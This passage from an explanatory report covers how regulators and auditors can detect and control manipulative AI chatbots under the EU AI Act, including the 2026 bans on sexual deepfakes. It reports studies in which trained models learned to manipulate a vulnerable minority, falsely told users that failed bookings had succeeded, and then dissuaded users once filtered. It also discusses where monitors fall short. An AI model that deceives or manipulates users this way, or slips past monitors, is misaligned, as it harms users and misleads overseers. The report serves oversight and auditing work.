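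The results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, so one reassuring trial on supplements is weak evidence about how a general-purpose system would affect people when it gives financial advice.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Averages can also hide manipulation of a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Only 2 per cent of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging the habit. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encourage their habit,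 while giving everyone else proper advice.

Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the change. If a chatbot misbehaves with only 2 per cent of users, an auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 per cent chance of finding no misbehaviour (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). An auditor who does find one or two bad conversations could easily dismiss them as accidents.

Attempts to fix the problem in training worked only partly. In another setting, a booking tool always failed, and the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a judge model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by mentioning the weather at their destination. The users were simulated, so we can't tell from the experiment how often real ratings would have this effect, but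 it does show that a model can find a vulnerable minority without being told to look for one.

### Blocking listed tactics

The most direct control is a list of tactics that the chatbot may not use, with a monitor to check each message. For a companion app, one entry might be

□ (Farewell → ○ Plain)

where ○ means "in the next reply". After a goodbye, the next reply must be a plain farewell. The engineer still has to define "plain". If she forbids questions and requests to stay, the rule stops "You're leaving already?" and "Please don't leave", but it passes "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people longest in the experiment. A fixed text is safer. If the shield replaces every answer to a goodbye with "Goodbye and take care", no judge has to interpret the reply.

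The monitor still has to recognise a goodbye, and many people never say one. De Freitas and colleagues examined three sets of conversations, in which the share containing a farewell phrase ranged from 11.5 to 23.2 per cent. An app can also try to keep users talking before they say goodbye. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of people who use companions, describes "endless coaxing", in which the chatbot ends every turn with another question. The farewell rule would miss this. The rule would also cut off replies that users need, for instance when someone says goodbye after mentioning suicide, so the shield needs an exception that sends such conversations to a crisis response.

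A judge can look for subtler tactics, but it makes errors. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) presents SHIELD, a supervising model that looks for manipulative engagement, over-attachment and similar problems. It detected 59 per cent of the problem cases and correctly passed 95 per cent of the others. If 100 of 10,000 replies were manipulative, a judge with those rates would catch 59 of them and raise 495 false alarms. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the test used single artificial exchanges. It therefore does not show how SHIELD would handle pressure that builds up over many turns.

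Tactics that depend on a false claim are easier to control, because the company can check the claim. The phone company could forbid its chatbot from writing deadlines, stock levels or discounts and have a program insert them from the price database. "This offer ends tonight" would then appear only when the offer does end tonight. A filter for urgent language would block true urgent messages, including ones like the nurse's warning, but this control allows them. It does not stop the chatbot from using flattery or guilt.

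### Paired tests

A tester can check whether a chatbot exploits vulnerable users by sending it pairs of requests that differ only in how vulnerable the user seems. Williams and colleagues used such pairs to illustrate what their model had learned.

Suppose the phone company sends each version of the widow's request 500 times. The chatbot recommends the €60 plan in 12 per cent of runs when the request leaves out the bereavement and in 20 per cent when it mentions it. The difference of 8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 3.5 to 12.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, and the company can get this evidence without any customer being harmed.

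The test must not penalise kindness, so the tester can compare the recommended price and the number of offers in the two sets of answers. If the tester checks only whether the answers differ, a chatbot that offers condolences and suggests taking time to decide will fail.

A paired test has a serious gap because a chatbot that pressures everybody equally will pass it. The tester also has to guess which signs of vulnerability matter. Williams and colleagues found that their models learned to target susceptible users even when the background information did not describe them as gullible. A company should therefore build its pairs from real conversations, particularly highly rated ones, by changing one detail at a time.

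### Removing the motive and the means

Product rules can prevent manipulation that nobody has thought to list. For example, a provider can remove an incentive to manipulate by not training its model on time spent, messages sent, purchases or users' ratings. An auditor can check this against a list of everything used to grade or select the model, which must include product experiments that favour versions with longer chats. Flourish's clean record fits the idea that incentives matter, but it is only one app and differs from the others in many ways.

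The drawback of this rule is that ratings also help a provider identify wrong or useless answers, and a model that learns nothing from them will improve more slowly. Sahbane and colleagues found the same trade-off on a smaller scale. When they removed an agent's ability to influence another player during training, the agent stopped deceiving. But an agent trained this way learned nothing in a game where it could earn points only by informing the other player. A shield that rejected only deceptive strategies let it learn to inform honestly.

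Removing the training incentive also does not remove motives that come from instructions. The chatbots in the bookshop trial needed no special training to sell sponsored books, because the researchers told them to. A shop can address this by keeping information about sponsorship out of the model's inputs. Its software can still place sponsored books first, with their ordinary descriptions, while the model answers customers' questions. The trial suggests that this would help a great deal, since neutral placement in the chat led only 26.8 per cent of people to a sponsored book, not significantly more than ordinary search. An auditor can check the model's inputs for signs of sponsorship. The shop loses some advertising income, with no obvious disadvantage to customers.

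The most obvious means of manipulation to remove is a stored profile of a customer's weaknesses. A provider can limit the chatbot's memory to permitted fields, such as language and current contract, and exclude loneliness, debt or grief. The chatbot then can't use what a customer confided in earlier conversations, though it can still react to what she writes in the current one. Limiting memory may also matter less than people expect. According to Akbulut and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found only small effects from personalisation and much larger ones from filling answers with facts, though another study found that tailored messages were more persuasive.

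The memory rule would also block some help. A recovering gambler might want the assistant to remember his addiction and never mention betting. The provider could let users add such instructions themselves and allow the model to use them only to withhold content.

### Disclosure

Labels and warnings are cheap, and an auditor can verify them in minutes, but the evidence that they protect people is poor. In the bookshop study, a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced the share of customers choosing sponsored books from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, which was not a statistically significant drop. If manipulation is defined as hidden influence, the labels might turn it into open persuasion, but more than half the customers still chose a sponsored book.

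Ibrahim and colleagues tested labels on a flattering chatbot that told 2,610 people they had been right in a real quarrel. One banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no banner, those who saw this warning trusted the chatbot slightly less, but they were about as sure they had been right and no more willing to make amends. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect.

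Warnings that appear at the right moment may do better. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool that watches a conversation and warns the user when a classifier detects a dark pattern. People followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations without the tool and 53.7 per cent with immediate warnings. When people had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0 per cent, which was not a significant improvement on having no tool. The study had only 150 participants in five groups, so the effect sizes are uncertain. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, which suggests that a "report manipulation" button would miss most cases.

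Warnings don't block manipulation, and they can cause harm. A patient who has read that an assistant "may pressure you" might ignore its accurate advice to go to hospital.

### Comparing groups after release

Only a comparison between groups of people can measure the effect that the legal ban describes. The phone company could randomly give half its customers the sales chatbot and the other half a version that answers questions without recommending plans. It could then compare purchases, cancellations, complaints and unpaid bills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the ethical problems of deliberately exposing people to manipulation as an obstacle to realistic research, but randomly withholding a sales feature raises fewer such problems.

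The number of customers needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company would need approximately these numbers:

| Effect of the sales chatbot | Customers in each group |
|---|---|
| Purchases of the expensive plan rise from 10% to 12% | 3,800 |
| Purchases rise by 20 points, but only among 2% of customers | 90,000 |
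| A serious harm doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000 customers | 235,000 |

A large phone company could manage the first two, but a small app could manage at most the first. Looking separately at vulnerable customers would make the second effect much easier to find, but the company would have to know who they are, which conflicts with the rule against keeping a profile of weaknesses. To avoid this, the company could survey volunteers about their circumstances and keep the answers where the chatbot and the sales department cannot reach them.

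Detecting slow effects takes longer trials. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day for 28 days. The researchers randomly varied the topic and whether people typed or spoke, and asked participants whether they would choose an AI, a human or both in various situations. The developer of a companion app could use the same design to find out whether users drift away from their friends.

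A trial of this kind can detect harmful influence even when nobody can identify the tactic. It cannot prevent the first harms or distinguish manipulation from good advice. If sales of the larger plan rise because the chatbot explains its benefits accurately, the company would be withdrawing it for honest persuasion. The company therefore also has to read a sample of the conversations and check whether customers who bought the plan use the extra data.

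### Manipulation in the Code of Practice

Companies that develop the most powerful models have another reason to run such tests. The AI Act requires them to manage "systemic risks", and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they must add safeguards and repeat the process until it is. They must also write scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

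Article 5 bans particular practices, whereas the Code calls for a forecast about a model that thousands of companies may use in ways its provider has not foreseen. Akbulut and colleagues read both as defining manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They also recommend measuring tactics, because a developer can observe a model's behaviour before release far more reliably than its effects on the public.

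A scenario is useful to an auditor if it names a test and a limit. "The model might manipulate consumers" is too vague to check. A more specific scenario, in which a shop instructs the model to promote sponsored products, can be tested in a trial like the one with e-books, and the provider can state in advance how large a shift in purchases it would accept.

The Code is for providers of general-purpose AI, but its chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models, as the chairs who drafted it explain in *AI Act Documents*. A companion app that runs on a small model would fall outside that chapter. Article 5 would still apply to the app, but the Code would not require its maker to write a scenario about what happens when a lonely user says goodbye.

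## How can a regulator or auditor tell whether the controls are adequate?

A company can collect test results, logs and trial data and still disagree with a regulator about whether its safeguards are good enough. Two newer bans in Article 5 contain a test for settling this, which the bans on manipulation and on reading emotions at work lack. The newer bans cover AI systems that generate realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added both bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

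The immediate cause was Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. After it gained a picture-editing function in late December 2025, users created and shared large numbers of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, according to *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026). A ban on purpose-built "nudification" apps would not have been enough, because Grok is a general-purpose system.

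### A ban that includes a test of design

The new Article 5(1a) makes a provider liable in either of two situations:

- **Prohibited purpose:** the provider intends the system to generate the material.
- **Missing safeguards:** the system's design makes the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". Those safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome and correct any misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

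In simplified notation, the rule for providers is

Intended ∨ (Foreseeable ∧ Reproducible ∧ ¬(Prevents ∧ Corrects)) → Forbidden

On this reading, a provider with an excellent filter still breaks the ban if it ignores reports of misuse. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, proposed a narrower rule in April 2026, while lawmakers were still negotiating. It would have covered only systems whose providers neither had adequate safeguards nor took corrective action (¬Prevents ∧ ¬Corrects). The final wording fits the stricter reading better, but a court could still have to decide.

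A deployer breaks the new bans only by using a system for the purpose of generating the material. Recital 12 of the regulation's preamble states that accidental generation does not count.

The same recital lists possible safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, screening prompts, classifying and filtering outputs, restricting uses, detecting abuse, and setting up a procedure for people to report material. A provider does not have to use them all. The European Union considers preventive measures adequate if they match the state of the art, are reasonable for the particular system, take foreseeable attempts at circumvention into account, and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. The word "demonstrably" matters to an auditor because a provider that has never tested its filter cannot demonstrate that the filter is adequate,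 even if it works.

The older bans are built differently:

| | Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Manipulation | Emotions at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's safeguards | Part of the legal test, unless the purpose itself is prohibited | Absent from the wording, but the Commission considers precautions | Absent from the wording, but the Commission accepts some restrictions on use |
| Deployer's purpose | Must be to generate the material | An objective or an effect is enough | Unclear for accidental inferences |
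| Evidence of effects on people | Not needed | Needed for most conditions | Needed only for exceptions |

A company can organise its evidence for the older bans in the same way, by showing that its safeguards prevent foreseeable violations and that it corrects the rest, but this would not give it the same legal protection. Dana's employer, which received a remark about her mood without asking for one, would have a much better defence if the emotion ban also excluded accidents. Its lawyers could argue that the new rule reflects how Article 5 should work generally. A regulator could answer that when lawmakers amended Article 5, they chose to apply the exclusion to only two bans.

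### Objections to the test

Seck and Maier, of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, criticised the drafts for not explaining which safeguards would be enough. The final text only partly addresses this objection, because recital 12 sets no threshold. "Sufficiently reduce" could mean one failure in a hundred attempts or one in a million, and the state of the art changes whenever someone builds a better filter.

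A fixed pass mark would also be a problem because the number of prohibited images it allows grows with the size of the service. If the limit were one failure in 10,000 requests, an app with 5,000 requests a month could produce about one prohibited image every two months, while a service with 50 million requests could produce 5,000 a month. Seck and Maier suggested instead requiring providers to explain how their safeguards work and how effective they expect them to be, in a form that independent experts can test. Article 5(1a) does not require this, but an auditor can still ask a provider for its filter's expected failure rate. If the provider states a rate, such as less than once in 10,000 attempts, an outsider can try to prove it wrong.

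Another objection is that determined users can get around any safeguard. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann consider it virtually impossible to rule this out, so they would not ban systems whose safeguards can be bypassed only with considerable effort. They would hold a third party liable, not the model's provider, if the third party removes a model's safeguards and builds its own application.

The final text partly follows this approach by covering only material that people can obtain without "significant technical modification". A cleverly worded request does not modify the system, so the provider has to prepare for the foreseeable ones. Retraining a downloaded model probably does count as a significant modification. Removing a filter that comes as a separate file with a downloadable model is harder to classify, because it changes the system but may take only a minute. An open-source developer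 cannot fix copies that other people already have. Under Recital 12, the assessment of corrective measures therefore depends partly on how the provider released the system.

Strict safeguards can block lawful material. A provider could pass every test of prevention by refusing to generate any picture of a person, but that would also stop medical simulations, virtual fitting rooms and images made with consent. Article 5(1a) does not penalise excessive blocking, but a breach can cost €35 million or more, so providers have a reason to block too much. The European Union argues that the bans are closely tailored because they require only reasonable measures and exclude consensual and unrealistic images. An auditor can check for excessive blocking by also sending lawful requests and reporting how many the system refuses.

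A provider whose system is intended for intimate images also needs a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. Seck and Maier warn that such checks could endanger the privacy of vulnerable groups, including sex workers, because a record that proves consent may also reveal someone's identity.

For a general-purpose system, a legal test that ignored safeguards would either forbid nearly every capable image generator or exempt all of them. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine groups including AlgorithmWatch, objected that lawmakers had rushed the bans, and pointed out that Article 112 of the Act already provided a procedure for reviewing the list. That complaint is fair, but it is not an argument against including safeguards in the test.

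### What a numerical test can establish

Suppose an auditor gives the support-line assistant 3,000 test calls, and none of the summaries attributes an emotion to an employee. If the assistant fails with probability p on each call, and the calls are independent, the chance of finding no failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If an auditor runs about 3,000 independent trials and finds no failures, they can report a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than that, a test of this size would find at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. As a rule of thumb, the 95 per cent upper bound after n trials without a failure is 3/n.

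Finding a few failures does not make the test useless, but the auditor needs more trials to support the same bound:

| Failures found | Trials needed for a 95% upper bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

The auditor has to choose the number of trials beforehand. If the company can extend the test after every failure until the result looks good, the bound no longer holds.

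The calls also have to be independent. Suppose the auditor wrote only 30 scripts and had 100 voices read each one. If the assistant always treats the 100 versions of a script alike, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is 9.5 per cent. Even a correlation of 0.1 between versions of the same script makes the 3,000 calls equivalent to about 275 independent ones, which raises the bound to 1.1 per cent. An auditor should therefore ask how many different situations a test covers, not just how many calls it includes.

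The bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. If all 3,000 calls were routine billing questions, the result doesn't show how the system treats furious callers. To get a separate bound of 0.1 per cent for each of five kinds of input, the auditor needs 3,000 trials of each. To be 95 per cent confident that all five bounds hold at once, the auditor needs about 4,600 of each, or 23,000 in all. Testing ordinary requests, however many, doesn't show how a system responds to someone trying to get around its safeguards.

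The person or model that marks the test can make mistakes too. If the marker misses one failure in five, 3,000 calls with no recorded failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.125 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

A low failure rate may also be poor protection against people who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent after 100 attempts and 63 per cent after 1,000. This matters for the new bans, where "reproducible" could mean that the same request usually works or that a patient user can usually get the material eventually. Since a program can easily send 1,000 requests, the auditor should report the success rate both per attempt and after many attempts.

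Generating child abuse material is normally a crime, even for someone testing whether an AI system can produce it. Recital 13 mentions that a defence under national law may cover legitimate testing and evaluation. An auditor needs to confirm that such a defence applies before testing starts.

### The evidence behind the number

A failure rate is useful only if the test measured the right thing on the system people actually use. An auditor of the support line would need at least the following evidence.

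| Evidence | What the company supplies | How the auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and its translation | The legal text, the formal rule, the reason for each threshold, and the conditions left out | Compare the rule's verdicts with lawyers' verdicts on the same scenarios |
| Coverage | A map of every route from a recording to a person who could read a remark about mood | Send a harmless labelled summary along each route and look for routes missing from the map |
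| Judge error rates | Misses and false alarms for each kind of input, with disputed cases shown separately | Have people label a fresh random sample, including summaries that the judge passed |
| Logs | Traces, verdicts, overrides, and the versions of the model and rule in use | Plant test events and see whether they appear |
| Corrections after misuse | Each report, its date, the cause, the repair and the repeat test | Report a planted fault, then try the original misuse again |

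Failure in any row can make good results in the others irrelevant. For example, if a control enforces the wrong rule, even a perfect log of its operation can't show whether the system complies with the ban.

A deadline makes the duty to correct errors checkable, but an auditor also needs evidence that the company has improved the control. Suppose Dana reports the remark that she "sounded resentful", and the company deletes it the same afternoon. The assistant may still write the same thing about somebody else tomorrow. The auditor should be able to trace the report to a cause, such as a setting that began sending audio to the model after an update. The evidence should show that the company then changed the setting, searched earlier summaries for similar remarks, and added the case to its tests.

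Dates and version numbers matter because a system's behaviour can change after an audit. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, give the example of a system that rebuilds the index it uses to look up documents. Its rate of false statements rises from 4 to 9 per cent, although the model's weights have not changed. They argue that the rebuild would not count as a "substantial modification" under the Act, so it would not trigger a new assessment. An audit from the month before would no longer describe the system in use.

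### Compliance criteria that a machine can check

Paul and Nandy turned the Act's duties for high-risk systems, in Articles 8 to 15, into 43 criteria that a program can check. They wrote the criteria in Rego, a language for automated policy checks, and grouped them into six modules:

| Module | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 |
| Output monitoring | 5 |
| Human oversight | 7 |
| Robustness testing | 9 |
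| Risk register | 8 |
| Audit logging | 7 |

The checks run when developers change the software, when they release it, and while it operates. Every passed check leaves a record that names the relevant article of the law. Where the Act uses a vague phrase such as "appropriate levels", the company has to choose a number and record where it came from. For robustness, a new version must reach

τ = max(floor, baseline − δ)

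Here the floor is a fixed minimum score, the baseline is a reference score, and δ is the permitted drop. With a floor of 0.90, a baseline of 0.97 and a permitted drop of 0.02, the new version needs at least 0.95. If the company used each release's score as the baseline for the next, the required score could fall gradually to 0.90 without any version failing. An auditor who reads the formula can spot this risk and ask how the company sets the baseline.

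Paul and Nandy compared their program with a manual audit of two business systems, an advisory chatbot handling 12,000 queries a day and a content generator producing 3,500 items a day. The program reproduced all 12 of the manual audit's findings, three of which could have led to penalties, and cut the audit work from 72 hours to 18. This is promising, but by the same reasoning as for the 3,000 calls, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 78 per cent for similar findings. The comparison also cannot reveal problems that both the program and the human auditors missed.

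*Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader framework that still relies on people for many checks. It divides verification methods into controls, which here means mainly safeguards and documentation put in place before release, and tests of how a system behaves. It also sorts them by whether they target data, models, processes or the final product. The framework links these methods to 11 groups of requirements, including human oversight, robustness, privacy and record keeping. An auditor might confirm that a human operator can take over the system at any time, or examine whether testers have attacked it to find weaknesses.

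Neither framework covers the Article 5 bans. Buscemi and colleagues leave them out because the Act bans those practices outright and places its most extensive duties on high-risk systems. Leaving them out makes sense for a product whose only purpose is forbidden, because a company must not sell it, but it works less well for a general-purpose assistant, whose provider has to show that a lawful product does not produce forbidden behaviour.

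The method could still be adapted to the ban on reading emotions at work. A program could check each night that:

- no audio file reached the assistant;
- every output field was on the permitted list;
- every exemption had an approver and an end date that had not passed;
- the output judge caught that day's planted remarks about mood.

For manipulation, a program could check that the company had completed a trial on the current version within the past year, and that the upper bound on the chatbot's effect was below the company's limit. It could not check whether the limit was low enough to prevent "significant harm", or whether the trial had included the customers most at risk. The company should therefore show its limit next to the result, so that a regulator can dispute the limit even if it accepts the calculation.

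### What authorities have done

In 2026, the main obstacle was often that no authority had the power to act. According to Soares (2026) in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, only eight member states had designated an authority to supervise the market under the Act by June. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that regulators could not enforce the Act until their parliaments had passed the necessary laws, and named Italy and Denmark as two of the few countries that had done so.

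In September 2026, Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections of prohibited AI practices, which included the telemarketing industry. Telemarketing is a sensible place to start because firms record their staff's voices and try to influence customers' decisions, so either of the older bans could apply. The agency supervises both bans, as its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* explains.

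Completing an inspection is not evidence that the inspected firms' controls work. For the emotion ban, an inspector can learn a lot in one visit by checking where the recordings go and playing the system a test call. For the manipulation ban, an inspector could find deceptive scripts or a sales target in the chatbot's instructions during the same visit, but could not find out how customers would have decided without the chatbot. Other companies would learn most from an account of which documents the inspectors requested, which tests they ran, and what they accepted as sufficient.

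An authority may also need to act before it has finished investigating. Provisions published by Retsinformation, Denmark's official legal database, allow a temporary ban on supplying an AI system that may pose a risk, for as long as the authority needs to examine its safety.

Supervision of a system built on a general-purpose model can be split between authorities. Under the July 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office generally has exclusive power to supervise the system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model. National authorities still supervise other companies that deploy the system. If the support-line assistant comes from the developer of its model, the AI Office would investigate the developer, and a national authority would investigate Dana's employer.

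Each company holds only part of the trace, so neither investigation would automatically produce all of it. The national authority can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. The two authorities would need to combine their evidence, and the companies could make that easier by using a shared identifier for each run.

### The privacy cost of keeping evidence

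If every company kept every conversation indefinitely, auditors would find it convenient, but customers and employees would be alarmed. People tell chatbots about debts, illnesses and family quarrels, and a complete archive would be useful to a thief or to a manager looking for a reason to dismiss someone.

A log can preserve what a control was supposed to prevent. If the shield blocks the sentence "Dana sounded resentful" but stores the draft as evidence, the company still has a record of an inference about her mood. The company should keep the sentence only briefly, where her supervisor and the personnel department cannot open it, then delete it and retain only the verdict and the version of the rule.

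Data protection law still applies to all these records. The European Union restated this in the July amendments, and recital 12 requires any tracking of misuse to comply fully with privacy law. NJORD Law Firm's *Datatilsynet intensiverer tilsyn med overvågning af ansatte i 2026* reports that Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, planned targeted inspections of employee monitoring that year, with access logs and AI tools among the technologies of concern. Datatilsynet's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) announced closer attention to organisations that unintentionally process personal data in publicly available AI tools, after many reports of data breaches. An employer that logs every question its staff put to an assistant, in order to comply with one law, could therefore breach data protection law.

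Removing names protects people's identities less than it appears to. EDRi and its co-signatories cite research in which advanced AI tools easily re-identified people in pseudonymised data. Even without her name, Dana's colleagues would probably recognise her from a few details about the call.

The company can limit the loss of privacy by keeping different evidence for different lengths of time. It can keep counts and verdicts for all conversations, and the full text only for a random sample, flagged cases and complaints. If the phone company handles a million conversations a month, a sample of 3,000 is 0.3 per cent of them. If careful reviewers find no violations in the sample, the upper bound on the violation rate is again 0.1 per cent. Lowering that bound to 0.01 per cent would require a sample of 30,000, which means keeping the full text of more people's conversations.

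Deleting the rest makes later investigations harder. A customer may realise only after three months that the chatbot misled her, when the company no longer has the text. To address this, the company can let customers download their own conversations and use a *tamper-evident* log to confirm later that a copy is genuine. For each event e, the log stores a fingerprint

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, H(eᵢ, rᵢ))

H is a function that turns any data into a short code, and r is a random number that stops outsiders from checking guesses at the text against the code. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to an auditor every evening, it cannot later change an old event without causing a mismatch. The company can delete an event's text and random number but keep the code H(eᵢ, rᵢ), so the auditor can still check the chain. The customer's download contains her text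 and its random numbers, which together must produce the stored codes. The method cannot prove that the company logged every event, so the auditor still has to plant some events.

Checking the two older bans requires different amounts of personal data. An auditor can check most controls for the emotion ban using actors' recordings, planted summaries and software settings, without opening any real calls. For the manipulation ban, the company needs data about real customers, but it can run a randomised comparison of their purchases and payments without reading their conversations. It needs transcripts only to find out why the results differ, and it can ask a smaller group of customers for permission to read theirs.
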